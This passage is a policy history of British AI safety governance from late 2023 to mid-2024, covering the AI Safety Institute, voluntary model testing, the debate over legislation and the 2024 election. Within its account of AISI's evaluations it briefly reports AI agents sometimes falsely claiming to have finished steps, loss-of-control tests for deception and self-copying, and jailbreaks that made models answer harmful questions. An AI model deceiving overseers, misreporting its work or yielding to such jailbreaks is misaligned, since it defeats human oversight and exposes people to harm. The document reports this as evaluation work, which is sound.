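On the same day, governments backed an international report on what scientists knew about frontier AI. Sunak had proposed it in his Royal Society speech. His model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. Bengio agreed to chair the group writing the first edition, initially called the "State of the Science" report.

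Britain commissioned the report, and AISI housed the staff who supported Bengio. Academics would write it with advice from a panel of experts whom the participating countries nominated. The academics would summarise existing research instead of carrying out new studies, and would not recommend policies. Leaving out recommendations made it easier for countries with very different views on regulation to take part, though the report could still inform a decision about legislation.

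The report was needed because governments at the summit disagreed about which risks deserved priority and had no common account of the evidence. Bengio's group published an interim version in May 2024. To continue the summits, South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual one within six months, and France agreed to host the next full meeting about a year later.

### The AI Safety Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce that Hogarth had been running since June. The institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), made the Taskforce "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem". Hogarth stayed on as chair, the Taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and its external advisers kept their role. The government still had to appoint a chief executive.

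The Taskforce's safety work had become a separate institute by November, but some of its other work stayed behind. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, noted that the department kept two functions: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. These were close to the purposes for which Sunak and Donelan had announced the £100 million in April.

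The AI Safety Institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced quickly and in ways nobody had expected. It had three functions: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and exchanging information with other governments, companies, academics and the public.

The first function was the most distinctive. Officials call such tests evaluations, and planned to begin with four subjects:

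- **Dual-use capabilities** are abilities that serve good or bad purposes. Testers would ask how much a model could help someone commit cyber-crime, acquire weapons or run a large disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts** include biased answers, manipulation, threats to privacy and damage to democratic institutions. Testers might study some of these only after release, using data on how people used the system.
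- **System safety and security** concerns the safeguards themselves. Testers would attack a system to find out whether a determined user could get round them.
- **Loss of control** tests would look for abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help or adapting to attempts to intervene. The institute might also track whether people could use AI to create more powerful AI.

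In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan argued for doing this testing inside government because tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge and could create legal problems for a private company. To find out whether a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, a tester has to know what useful advice would look like. Company researchers do not usually have that information, and the state has good reasons not to give it to them.

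The research function was partly a response to the weakness of the tests. A model may have an ability that testers fail to bring out, so a reassuring result can mean that the model is safe or that the test was poor. The founding document acknowledged this problem and gave the institute the job of reducing it. It also allowed the institute to research promising ideas for building AI more safely that companies and universities were neglecting. Under the third function, AISI could act as an intermediary between rival companies, which competition law and commercial secrecy sometimes prevent from sharing information directly. All such sharing would be voluntary.

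By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It also had priority access to the government's new AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the network was worth £300 million and would increase Britain's public computing power for AI thirtyfold. The institute started with two foreign partners, its American counterpart and the government of Singapore.

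AISI had no regulatory powers. Its founding document states that it "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions about releasing models. It would not certify systems as safe, and developers did not have to pass its evaluations. Its access to models was also unsettled. Companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and officials wrote that they would "seek" the same for the institute. Declining to certify models was sensible because tests could prove so little, and it kept the institute from endorsing a product that might later cause harm.

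In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords, Viscount Camrose (2024), the junior minister for AI, said that the institute reported to the technology secretary, who would update Parliament in the usual way. He added that the institute would publish findings where appropriate, taking account of commercial and national-security secrets, which left ministers and the institute to decide what MPs and peers would see.

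### The institute's first budget

Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described £100 million as "start-up funding" for the Taskforce. The government promised to fund AISI by continuing the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount until the end of the decade, but the founding document did not state the sum. The official documents of 2023 therefore do not support the figure some accounts give for AISI's funding, which is about £700 million over seven years, or £100 million a year.

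On 28 November, according to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked Camrose about a budget she thought was "£100 million per annum". Camrose replied that he thought it was about £65 million a year, or £400 million in total. Those figures are roughly consistent over the six financial years from 2024–25 to 2029–30, since six times £65 million is £390 million. Harding's question suggests how the £700 million figure arose, since mistaking the original £100 million for an annual budget and counting from 2023–24 gives that total.

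Adding all of the original £100 million to Camrose's total gives about £500 million, still far short of £700 million. A later allocation also fits the lower figure better. *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, a summary of the 2025 spending review by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists £240 million for the institute. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years, so that is at most £80 million a year.

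Even the £400 million depended on the institute showing that it still needed the money, and a later government could change the amount. But it was a large budget for a testing unit of a few dozen people, and because it covered more than one year, the institute could more easily recruit researchers who might not have left a well-paid job for a one-year project.

### Contemporary verdicts

Sunak said the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". Kinnard called them "arguably modest". Gill's view was closer to Sunak's. He thought the aims were narrow, but considered the package at the upper end of what had looked plausible two weeks earlier, given how late the main guests had confirmed and how easily the event could have made Britain look lightweight.

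Hardman was more doubtful in her Spectator article *What has Sunak’s AI summit achieved?* She noted that the government could not enforce a voluntary agreement on testing and would have to keep the companies on its side, although its relations with the large technology firms had been poor for years. She expected that many more summits would be needed before anyone knew whether the agreement meant anything. She and Gill can both be right, because he compared the summit with expectations and she asked whether the agreement would work.

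Hardman also thought that Sunak had failed to put Britain in charge, because he had hoped for a single institute and the United States set up its own. Harris announced it in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November, during the summit. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* reported that British officials had insisted before the summit that her speech would not overshadow it. Gill likewise suspected that other countries had humoured Britain's claim to leadership as much as embraced it. But a second institute was not necessarily bad for safety, since American companies had more reason to cooperate with their own government and the two institutes had already agreed to work together.

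Harris argued in the same speech that governments should address "the full spectrum" of AI risks, not only existential threats. British critics had been making a similar complaint about present harms for weeks. Hardman reported that the organisers had refused to invite the Trades Union Congress, the federation that represents most British unions, which allowed unions to say that Sunak was not interested in AI's effects on jobs and workers' rights. The Science Media Centre published academic criticism that Sunak wanted companies to stop marking their own homework but seemed content to let them continue, and that the summit focused little on agreed limits.

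The organisers replied that they had consulted widely. In the weeks before the summit they gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain, partly through events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK. By Camrose's count, ministers alone held about 100 meetings. The organisers also said that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing ones, and that delegates had discussed bias, disinformation and inequality on both days. Delegates called for governments to tackle present harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks.

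This is a fair answer to the charge that the organisers ignored civil society, some of whose leaders were in the room, but it is less convincing about how much influence civil society had. A union that speaks to an official in October has less say than a company whose chief executive attends the meeting where governments settle the testing plan. The plan did include societal risks, and AISI had a remit to test for them, but ministers were vague about who would do that work. When the Bishop of Leeds asked whether the institute employed ethicists, Camrose did not know. The bishop was not satisfied when an official replied that the institute would need to involve them and that Rumman Chowdhury, who had sat on the board of a government advisory body on data ethics, was now one of its advisers.

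For many people, the most memorable part of the event was Sunak's interview with Musk, held in front of business guests at Lancaster House in London after the summit. Musk compared AI to a magic genie, predicted that work would become optional and discussed off-switches for humanoid robots. Musk's social network, X, streamed the conversation afterwards, and the two men took no questions from journalists. Gill found Sunak oddly deferential, noting that he had not challenged Musk's assertions and had sought Musk's approval for inviting China. Gill wondered whether Sunak had needed to concede so much to secure the interview.

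The news coverage was nonetheless more favourable to Sunak than it might have been. Gill observed that the main television bulletins focused much more on driverless cars and possible cures for cancer than on machines making people obsolete, which suited Sunak because he wanted the public to trust the technology. Still, Gill doubted that voters would take much notice of the summit.

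## Voluntary testing and the decision not to legislate, November 2023 to May 2024

After Bletchley, Sunak's case against an early law depended on voluntary testing. If companies let AISI examine new models before release, the government could learn about the dangers first and legislate later, if it had to. Over the next six months AISI built a strong team and published its first results, but it had much less success in getting access to models before release. By April 2024 newspapers were reporting that civil servants had started work on a law.

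### Donelan rules out a bill

On 13 December 2023 Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Donelan whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. She said no, mostly because of time, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The next set of models would arrive within six months, she said, while a bill takes about a year on average and AISI could start testing straight away. She also said every country would have to legislate eventually, but like Sunak she did not want to rush and stifle innovation.

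In August, Clark's committee had called for a "tightly-focussed" bill in the November King's Speech, because the coming election meant the next chance to pass one would not come until late 2025. Clark asked Donelan how a single clause could stifle innovation if it only created the duty on regulators that her white paper had proposed. She replied that it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on that duty alone.

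That did not answer his question, though such a bill would indeed have achieved little for frontier AI, since it would not have given AISI access to any models before release. Her argument about time is weaker, because if a law takes a year to pass, the government has a reason to start early, even though it also needs something else in the meantime.

### Access to unreleased models

AISI had begun testing models by early February 2024. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), AISI chose models based on how accessible it expected them to be and the risk that they had harmful abilities, which it estimated from evidence such as the computing power used to train them.

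That week the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted AISI to speed up its safety tests. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, wrote that they did not know how long the tests would take or what would happen if AISI found a fault. The Bletchley plan had not settled either point. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* listed Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies involved.

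The government told the newspaper that it would share its findings with developers as appropriate. If testers found risks, the government would expect developers "to take any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind said it was working with AISI and wanted to help establish robust evaluations and best practice. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

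Ministers could expect companies to fix faults before launch but could not force them to. The companies also had a fair complaint, since it is hard to plan a launch around a test with no fixed length or agreed consequences. A law or a detailed contract could have settled both matters.

In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do the same. Two days earlier, MPs had asked Donelan in the Commons which models AISI would test before release, and she had not told them.

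In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, Hogarth wrote that AISI had tested one frontier model before deployment, as the chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. He also wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more later. He did not name the model or the companies.

Hogarth's account is compatible with Politico's. A single test before release is roughly what one would expect from Politico's report, and "engagement" can mean negotiations as well as tests. That was little testing for a period in which Donelan had expected a new set of models. But a company that had not yet given access had not necessarily refused it, and AISI was still hiring people to run the tests. By October 2024 AISI was reporting "several pre-deployment tests", so access did improve without a law, although the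 companies could still withdraw it.

Recruitment went better. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on its advisory board. It had released its evaluation software, Inspect, free for anyone to use, and had agreed with its American counterpart to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. It was also about to open an office in San Francisco. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, Donelan called the new office "British leadership in AI in action". It would also put British testers closer to the American companies whose cooperation they depended on.

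### The first published evaluations

On 20 May AISI published *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which gives results for five large language models already in public use and identifies them only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

Testers measured the models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to get past an obstacle to find hidden text. They used 83 public exercises written for high-school students and 12 for university students. The models may have seen public exercises and their answers in training, so the testers added 10 private ones written by experts. A model passed an exercise if it succeeded in any of three attempts. The best models solved more than half of the school exercises. At university level they could sometimes work out how a file had been built, but they made no progress on the other kinds of problem. The models did about as well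 on the private exercises, which suggests that they had not simply memorised answers.

For chemistry and biology, AISI compared the models with people who had doctorates or relevant work experience, using over 600 private questions. The experts could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. An automated grader marked the models' replies. It rarely passed an answer that human graders thought wrong, but it agreed with them less on which answers were partly right.

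Testers also had three models use software tools to attempt tasks without supervision, and sorted the tasks by how long a skilled engineer would need. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and Green completed under 10%. Purple and Blue completed none of the longer tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours. They planned well at first but did not test their solutions enough, and sometimes wrongly reported that they had finished a step.

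The results on safeguards were the most worrying. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and AISI tried to get round that training in four of the models with simple tricks known as jailbreaks. One well-known jailbreak tells the model to begin its reply with words of agreement. Most models rarely complied with harmful requests without a jailbreak, although Green answered up to 28% of AISI's private set of harmful questions. When AISI used jailbreaks, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The jailbreaks barely reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too.

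Several models already on sale had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and their safeguards could not reliably stop someone from extracting it. This falls well short of showing that a model could help a novice make a weapon, because answering questions is only part of the work. AISI was starting randomised trials to measure how much a model improves what people can do. It stressed that its results did not show any model to be "safe" or "unsafe". The results describe only the models of spring 2024.

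The exercise shows that AISI could do competent technical work, but it provides little evidence about the value of early access, because the models were already public and the jailbreaks used only queries that any customer could send. AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, but it did not publish what the developers did in response. Keeping the models anonymous may have helped to keep the companies cooperative, but it also prevented customers and MPs from knowing which company's model had answered more than a quarter of the harmful questions without a jailbreak.

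### The conditions for a law

On 6 February 2024 the UK government published its response to the consultation on the March 2023 white paper. The government kept to its plan of relying on existing regulators for most uses of AI, but officials now accepted that this might not be enough for the most capable general-purpose models.

Officials used an invented example to explain their reasoning. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company that built it on a foreign developer's foundation model. Because the model was trained on biased employment records, the tool unfairly rejects a well-qualified applicant. The law commonly places liability on the last business in the chain, here the accountancy firm, even though it may be the least able to correct the fault. Officials wrote that developers of the most capable models "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities",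 while their systems present some of the greatest potential risks.

The response also outlined what a law might contain. It would apply to the few companies building the most powerful general-purpose models. Officials would identify these models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of their abilities in dangerous fields, using thresholds that would be adjusted as the technology advanced. Companies might have to be open about training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance, and take steps to prevent misuse and unfair bias. Officials also asked when it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

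Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements* (2024) called this the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough. Ministers described it as a "pro-innovation case for further targeted binding requirements" in *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the government press release issued with the response.

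But they were not ready to introduce any. Before legislating, the government would have to conclude that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and officials had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- it could not be sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
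- a law would reduce the risks significantly without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

Ministers gave general reasons for not legislating, without explaining why each of these conditions was unmet. They repeated Sunak's argument from October that the risks were not yet well enough understood. They added that a law passed too soon could quickly become out of date, and that an approach without legislation would be easier to adapt.

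This is a coherent case for delay, but the response also contains much of the evidence against it. Officials wrote that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the developers of the most powerful models. They also warned that competition between the companies was intense and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. On the government's own analysis, therefore, the conditions on legal powers and voluntary measures were close to being met. The decision to wait depended mainly on the other two conditions, which concern whether officials knew enough to write a good law.

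It was also hard for outsiders to tell whether the conditions for legislating had been met. If companies were withholding models from AISI, that should have been a reason to legislate, but ministers did not say how many refusals would justify a law, or what a model would have to be able to do. They promised to discuss possible measures with experts in the summer and to publish an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024.

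### Officials begin drafting

In mid-April the Financial Times reported that officials were beginning to write a law. Bloomberg News' *UK Starts Drafting AI Regulations for Most Powerful Models* (2024) gave a similar account, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that policy officials in the technology department were in the early stages of drafting, that no bill was imminent, and that ministers would probably wait for the summit in France, in late 2024 or early 2025, before opening a consultation.

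Accounts of what the law would do varied. ITPro's *UK AI regulation* reported that it might require companies to share their algorithms with the government and provide evidence of their safety testing. City AM's *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models* reported that it would probably limit the production of large language models, a far more drastic measure. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) described speculation that ministers might make the voluntary safety assessments compulsory, which would come closest to solving AISI's problem with access. All three relayed the same Financial Times report, so they are not independent sources, and the plans were at such an early stage that officials may not have chosen between the options.

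The work seems to continue the February response, which had already described a law of this kind and promised more work on it, though ITPro presented it as a departure from the government's light-touch policy. Asked about the plans, Sunak's spokesman, Dave Pares, repeated that Britain was in no "rush" and that all countries would eventually need some form of AI legislation. An election had to take place by late January 2025, so a bill that waited for the French summit and then a consultation would almost certainly have been left to the next government.

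In separate work on copyright, officials had proposed letting people and companies opt out of having their work used to train language models. The creative industries and technology companies disagreed about the idea, and Sunak's office had not decided whether to consult on it.

### The committee's final report

Clark's committee published its final report on AI on 28 May, six days after Sunak called the election. The committee, six of whose 11 members were Conservatives, recommended that the next government "stand ready to introduce new AI-specific legislation" if existing laws, regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

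The committee largely agreed with the government in principle, but wanted ministers to be much more precise about how they would decide. It asked them to explain which measures would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. It also wanted a review for Parliament every three months, assessing whether the criteria had been met. MPs could then have judged for themselves whether the case for waiting still held.

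The committee asked for similar openness about AISI. It said the government should disclose which models AISI had tested before release, what AISI had found, what the developers had changed, and whether they had declined any changes AISI asked for. It also wanted ministers to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons. In the press release for the report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2024), Clark repeated the call to name companies.

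The committee relied on Politico's report and said the problem would undermine AISI's mission "if true". Without similar caution, it described any refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. Clifford had told the committee that the companies agreed to pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks, which supports that reading. But the published statement was much vaguer, so a company that withheld a model could reasonably have denied breaching the agreement.

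The committee also thought the £10 million that the government had announced for regulators was "clearly insufficient". Divided equally among 14 of them, it would give each one about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain, though this comparison does not show how much the regulators needed. The committee thought the government should not ignore the danger to humanity as a whole but should concentrate mainly on the "here and now".

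The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, read the report as politely sceptical of light-touch regulation. Clark was gentler, calling the government "active and forward-looking" and saying it was right to work through existing regulators. The official reply, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), did not appear until 10 January 2025, when Labour was in office.

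### Labour's policy in opposition

Labour had considered going much further than Sunak. In June 2023 Lucy Powell, then its digital spokesperson, suggested to The Guardian that companies should need a licence to build large AI models, comparing the models with medicines and nuclear power. Under licensing, a company has to satisfy a public body before it goes ahead, so any delay or doubt holds it back, whereas voluntary testing leaves the company to decide whether to wait before releasing a model.

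By February 2024 Labour had a more modest proposal. Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, promised to replace the voluntary agreement from Bletchley with a statutory one. Companies would have to carry out safety tests and share the results with the government, according to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*. Kyle said politicians and regulators had been "behind the curve" on social media and that Labour would not repeat the mistake with AI. He spoke shortly after the mother of Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager, called for tighter controls on social media.

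The comparison is partly fair, since Parliament passed the Online Safety Act only in 2023, long after the large platforms had become part of daily life. But it does not show what a law on AI should contain. Kyle's proposal would also have solved only part of AISI's problem. Under a duty to share test results, the government would have learned what companies had found, but AISI was having difficulty getting the models to run its own tests. If the law required only that results be shared, the government would still have to rely on companies' tests of their own models.

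The parties were therefore closer than their slogans suggested. Both expected to put duties on a small group of developers at some point, and the law that officials were reportedly considering in April also involved evidence of safety testing. They differed mainly on timing. Labour had promised to act, while the Conservatives had set conditions for acting and would judge for themselves when those were met.

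| | Conservative government | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Voluntary testing covered the companies in the Bletchley plan. A future law would cover the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. | Technology companies developing AI, with no draft law to define them |
| **What companies must share** | Nothing by law. The law reported in April might require algorithms and evidence of safety testing. | Results of safety tests |
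| **Penalty** | None. The February response left enforcement as an open question. | None announced |
| **When decided** | Undecided, with an update due by the end of 2024 | Promised in February 2024, for after an election victory |

Neither party had told voters whether it preferred fines or a power to delay releases. The omission mattered because a large developer could treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, whereas a power to delay a release would change its plans.

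### The Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea held the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Donelan said she wanted to use it to set new international standards on AI safety. The summit produced another set of voluntary promises, but from more companies than at Bletchley and with more detail about how the companies should govern themselves.

Sixteen leading developers agreed to eight commitments on the "severe risks" of the most advanced AI. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the aims were for companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for developing and releasing them safely, and to be appropriately open about their approach with outsiders, including governments. The companies promised to report on their progress by the French summit in early 2025. Each also agreed to define the level of risk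 it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

This last promise went further than anything agreed at Bletchley. But each company would choose its own threshold and decide whether a model had crossed it. AISI could comment on those decisions only as far as a company let it see the model and the evidence, so the Seoul commitments did not resolve the problem of access.

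In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information. The companies had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). By Politico's account, Google DeepMind had been the most cooperative company with AISI in the spring of 2024. The lawmakers appealed to the company in public because they had no legal duty to point to and no regulator to complain to.

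Sunak called the general election on 22 May, the second day of the Seoul summit. His ministers had promised an update by the end of the year on new duties for developers, and responsibility for it passed to the next government.

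## Why the Conservatives did not campaign on AI safety

In the six weeks between the Seoul summit and the election, the Conservatives said very little about AI safety. ITPro's *Conservative Party outlines tech sector plans in new manifesto* (2024) noted that the words "AI" and "digital" rarely appeared in the manifesto. Thomas's *AI will change everything*, written for the Spectator during the campaign, called it "recklessly irresponsible" for politicians to argue about stealth taxes and energy drinks while ignoring a technology that might endanger humanity.

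Neither Sunak nor the people who ran his campaign seem to have explained the omission in public, so any account is largely inference. There are five plausible explanations: few voters were thinking about AI, Labour had promised tougher rules, the government's record had brought voters no tangible benefit, the party was concentrating on its core supporters, and the policy belonged to Sunak rather than to his party. There is strong evidence that few voters were thinking about AI, but few named tax either, and tax dominated the campaign. The most convincing account therefore combines voters' lack of interest in AI with the party's need to hold on to its remaining supporters.

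### Few voters had AI on their minds

If the Conservatives did not campaign on AI safety because it would win them few votes, polls should show that hardly anyone named AI as an important issue. Polls on salience, or how much an issue is on voters' minds, are the relevant ones because a person can want strict rules for AI and never think about them when deciding how to vote.

An open question is the best test of public concern because people can give any answer they like. Interviewers for Ipsos' *Issues Index June 2024* (2024), a regular telephone poll, asked 1,000 adults in Great Britain to name the most important issue facing the country and any other important issues. Across the two questions, 41% mentioned the NHS, 33% the economy, 30% immigration and 29% inflation. AI is not among the 39 issues listed in the results, which include a few, such as the countryside and the Royal Family,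 that fewer than one person in 200 mentioned. Any mentions of AI must have been counted under "Other", which made up 4% of answers on the most important issue, or under a related heading such as unemployment. AI was also missing from Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2024* (2024), whose interviews took place in the days after the vote.

In June only 2% mentioned pandemic diseases and 1% nuclear weapons, the two dangers Sunak had compared with AI. Voters may have left out AI partly because they seldom name any catastrophic risk.

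Other pollsters gave people a list to choose from. YouGov's weekly tracker, *The most important issues facing the country*, lets people tick up to three issues. *'Nowcasting' policy positions from party manifestos in the UK general election 2024* (Leslie, 2024) reproduces its figures for 10 June, which were led by the economy (51%), health (49%) and immigration (40%). The Office for National Statistics let people choose more than one issue, and the cost of living and the NHS came top with 87% each (ONS, 2024). AI does not appear in either set of headline figures, but this is weaker evidence than Ipsos's because people could not choose AI if it wasn't on the list.

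The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, could provide a better measure. Fieldhouse, Green and colleagues surveyed 31,582 people online in June and July 2024 for *Wave 28 of the 2014-2024 British Election Study Internet Panel* (2024). The study asks people to name the most important issue in their own words, and *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?* tested whether language models could sort such answers into 50 categories. Nobody seems to have published a count of the answers about AI. A count would be useful because even one person in a thousand would be about 30 people in a sample of that size.

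People had opinions about AI when pollsters asked. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 62% of respondents said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 41% wanted an independent regulator to be responsible for its safe use. Most of this survey took place before ChatGPT had made much impression on the public. The first figure rose to 72% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), published after the election.

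The government had its own evidence of public concern. In August 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's survey *Public attitudes to data and AI* asked people for one word to describe how they felt about AI. About one in eight of those who gave a valid answer wrote "scary", by far the most common reply. From a list of possible risks, 34% chose humans losing control of AI as one of the greatest, more than twice as many as chose biased and unfair outcomes (14%). Sunak's interest in loss of control was therefore closer to public opinion than his critics suggested. But the question about risks began by telling people that AI might pose them, so the answers show what worried people once someone had raised the subject.

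| Survey | Dates | Sample | Question | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, June | 5–11 June 2024 | 1,000 adults, telephone | "What would you say is the most important issue facing Britain today?", then other important issues | Not listed; 4% of adults gave an "Other" answer to the first question, 11% to either question |
| Ipsos, July | 5–10 July 2024 | 1,009 adults, telephone | Same | Not listed; 3% of adults gave an "Other" answer to the first question, 9% to either question |
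| YouGov | Figures for 10 June 2024 | 971 to 5,226 adults in each wave | Up to three "most important issues facing the country at this time", from a list | Not among the nine issues Leslie gives |
| ONS | 5–30 June 2024 | 1,540 adults | "What do you think are important issues facing the UK today?", from a list | Not among the headline issues |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 11–23 August 2023 | 4,225 adults, online | Up to three of "the greatest risks from the use of AI in society", from a list | Job losses 45%, loss of control 34% |
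| Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute | November–December 2022 | 4,010 adults, mostly online | What would make people more comfortable with AI | Laws and regulations 62% |

### How many votes AI could have moved

An issue's effect on an election is roughly the share of voters who decide their vote on it, multiplied by one party's net lead among them. In the example below, the share comes from Ipsos' June poll, but the lead is invented.

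Suppose that everyone in Ipsos' "Other" category was thinking of AI, which is certainly far too generous, and that the issue decided their votes. That makes 4% of voters. Suppose also that these people preferred the Conservatives to Labour by 60% to 40%, a net lead of 20 points. Then:

4% × 20% = 0.8%

If AI had been decisive for 4% of voters, it would have been worth 0.8 percentage points to the Conservatives, or about 230,000 votes. They lost to Labour by 10 points, or about 2.9 million votes. If AI was decisive for 0.5% of voters, which is more realistic but may still be too high, the effect falls to 0.1 points, or fewer than 30,000 votes. Even if the whole 4% had switched from Labour to the Conservatives, the gap would have narrowed by only 8 points, because each switch takes a vote from one party and adds it to the other.

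This is a good reason for a party to focus on other subjects, but it holds only if a campaign cannot make people care about an issue. Public concern can change a great deal. A month before the 2019 election, 57% of people named Brexit as an important issue, according to Ipsos' *Concern about NHS rises to equal highest since 2020*, and by June 2024 only 5% did. However, Brexit had dominated politics for years before 2019, while Sunak had only six weeks to raise concern about AI safety.

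AI's low salience explains why nobody forced Sunak to talk about it, but doesn't fully explain why he chose not to. Parties do campaign on subjects that few voters raise themselves, if they expect to gain by it. Only 7% of people in Ipsos' June poll mentioned tax, and 2% thought it the most important issue, yet it dominated the campaign, as Full Fact's *What politicians HAVEN’T talked about during the election campaign* (2024) described. In one week the fact-checking charity used AI tools to monitor nearly 700 hours of broadcasting and detected more than 60 repeated false claims about tax from the two main parties. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because tax affects the cost of living, which worried many voters.

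### Labour had promised tougher rules

The Conservatives may have avoided the subject because a debate about AI safety would have helped Labour. If so, one would expect voters to have preferred Labour's position and Labour to have tried to exploit that preference.

There is some evidence that Labour had the more popular policy. Most people said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, and Labour was promising legislation. It had also found a weakness in Sunak's position. *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite*, a Politics.co.uk feature from November 2023, reported that Labour's Peter Kyle had called Sunak an "inaction man" for warning of threats to national security and then refusing to rush into regulation. According to the feature, Labour had a point, since Sunak was comparing the risks with pandemics and nuclear war while asking people not to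 be alarmed. Any Conservative who raised the subject during the campaign would have had to explain why the government had no bill.

But Labour made little use of its advantage. The data company Aiimi counted posts on X that mentioned AI between 30 November 2022 and 28 June 2024, and Startups Magazine (2024) published the results. Starmer had mentioned AI twice and Kyle five times, compared with 71 times for Sunak and 198 for Donelan. The count covers 19 months rather than the campaign alone, includes every kind of AI, and leaves out speeches and interviews. Even so, Starmer would probably have mentioned AI more often if Labour's strategists had thought it would win votes.

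Parties may also campaign on an issue because they differ on it. The Politics.co.uk feature suggested that Sunak might use AI against Labour by presenting the Conservatives as the party of innovation, but raised the question of whether voters would care enough. The parties did differ on AI in 2024. Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, found AI pledges in nearly all the manifestos, with some parties most concerned about regulation and others about the public interest or innovation.

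A poll asking which party people trusted more on AI would test this explanation directly. Without one, the explanation is inferred from general support for regulation, and Labour's own silence is evidence against it.

### A record that voters could not feel

By May 2024 Sunak could point to a summit, an international declaration and a research institute, but none of these had shortened hospital waiting lists or reduced household bills. If that is why the Conservatives did not campaign on AI safety, we would expect the party to have preferred talking about achievements that people noticed in their own lives, and the summit to have made little impression on voters.

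AISI's work is particularly hard to campaign on. If testers find a dangerous ability and the developer removes it before release, the public sees nothing happen. AISI's first published results also didn't name the models tested, so a minister could not use them to show that the government had made a particular product safer. Gill had already doubted that voters would notice the summit.

The government had also done little about the risk that worried people most. In its survey, 45% chose job losses as one of the greatest risks from AI, and 43% expected AI to harm job opportunities for people like them. The Bletchley Park summit offered little reassurance to voters worried about their jobs, because it concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and its organisers had not invited the main union federation.

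Still, parties often campaign on protection against things that may never happen. Sunak himself made security one of his main themes in 2024, and most voters do not feel the benefit of a defence policy from week to week. He could have presented AISI as part of national security, since it tested whether models could help with weapons and cyber-attacks. He could also have talked about more tangible benefits, such as better healthcare, which 51% of respondents to the government's survey expected AI to bring for themselves and their families. But that campaign would have been about using AI, and might not have drawn attention to safety.

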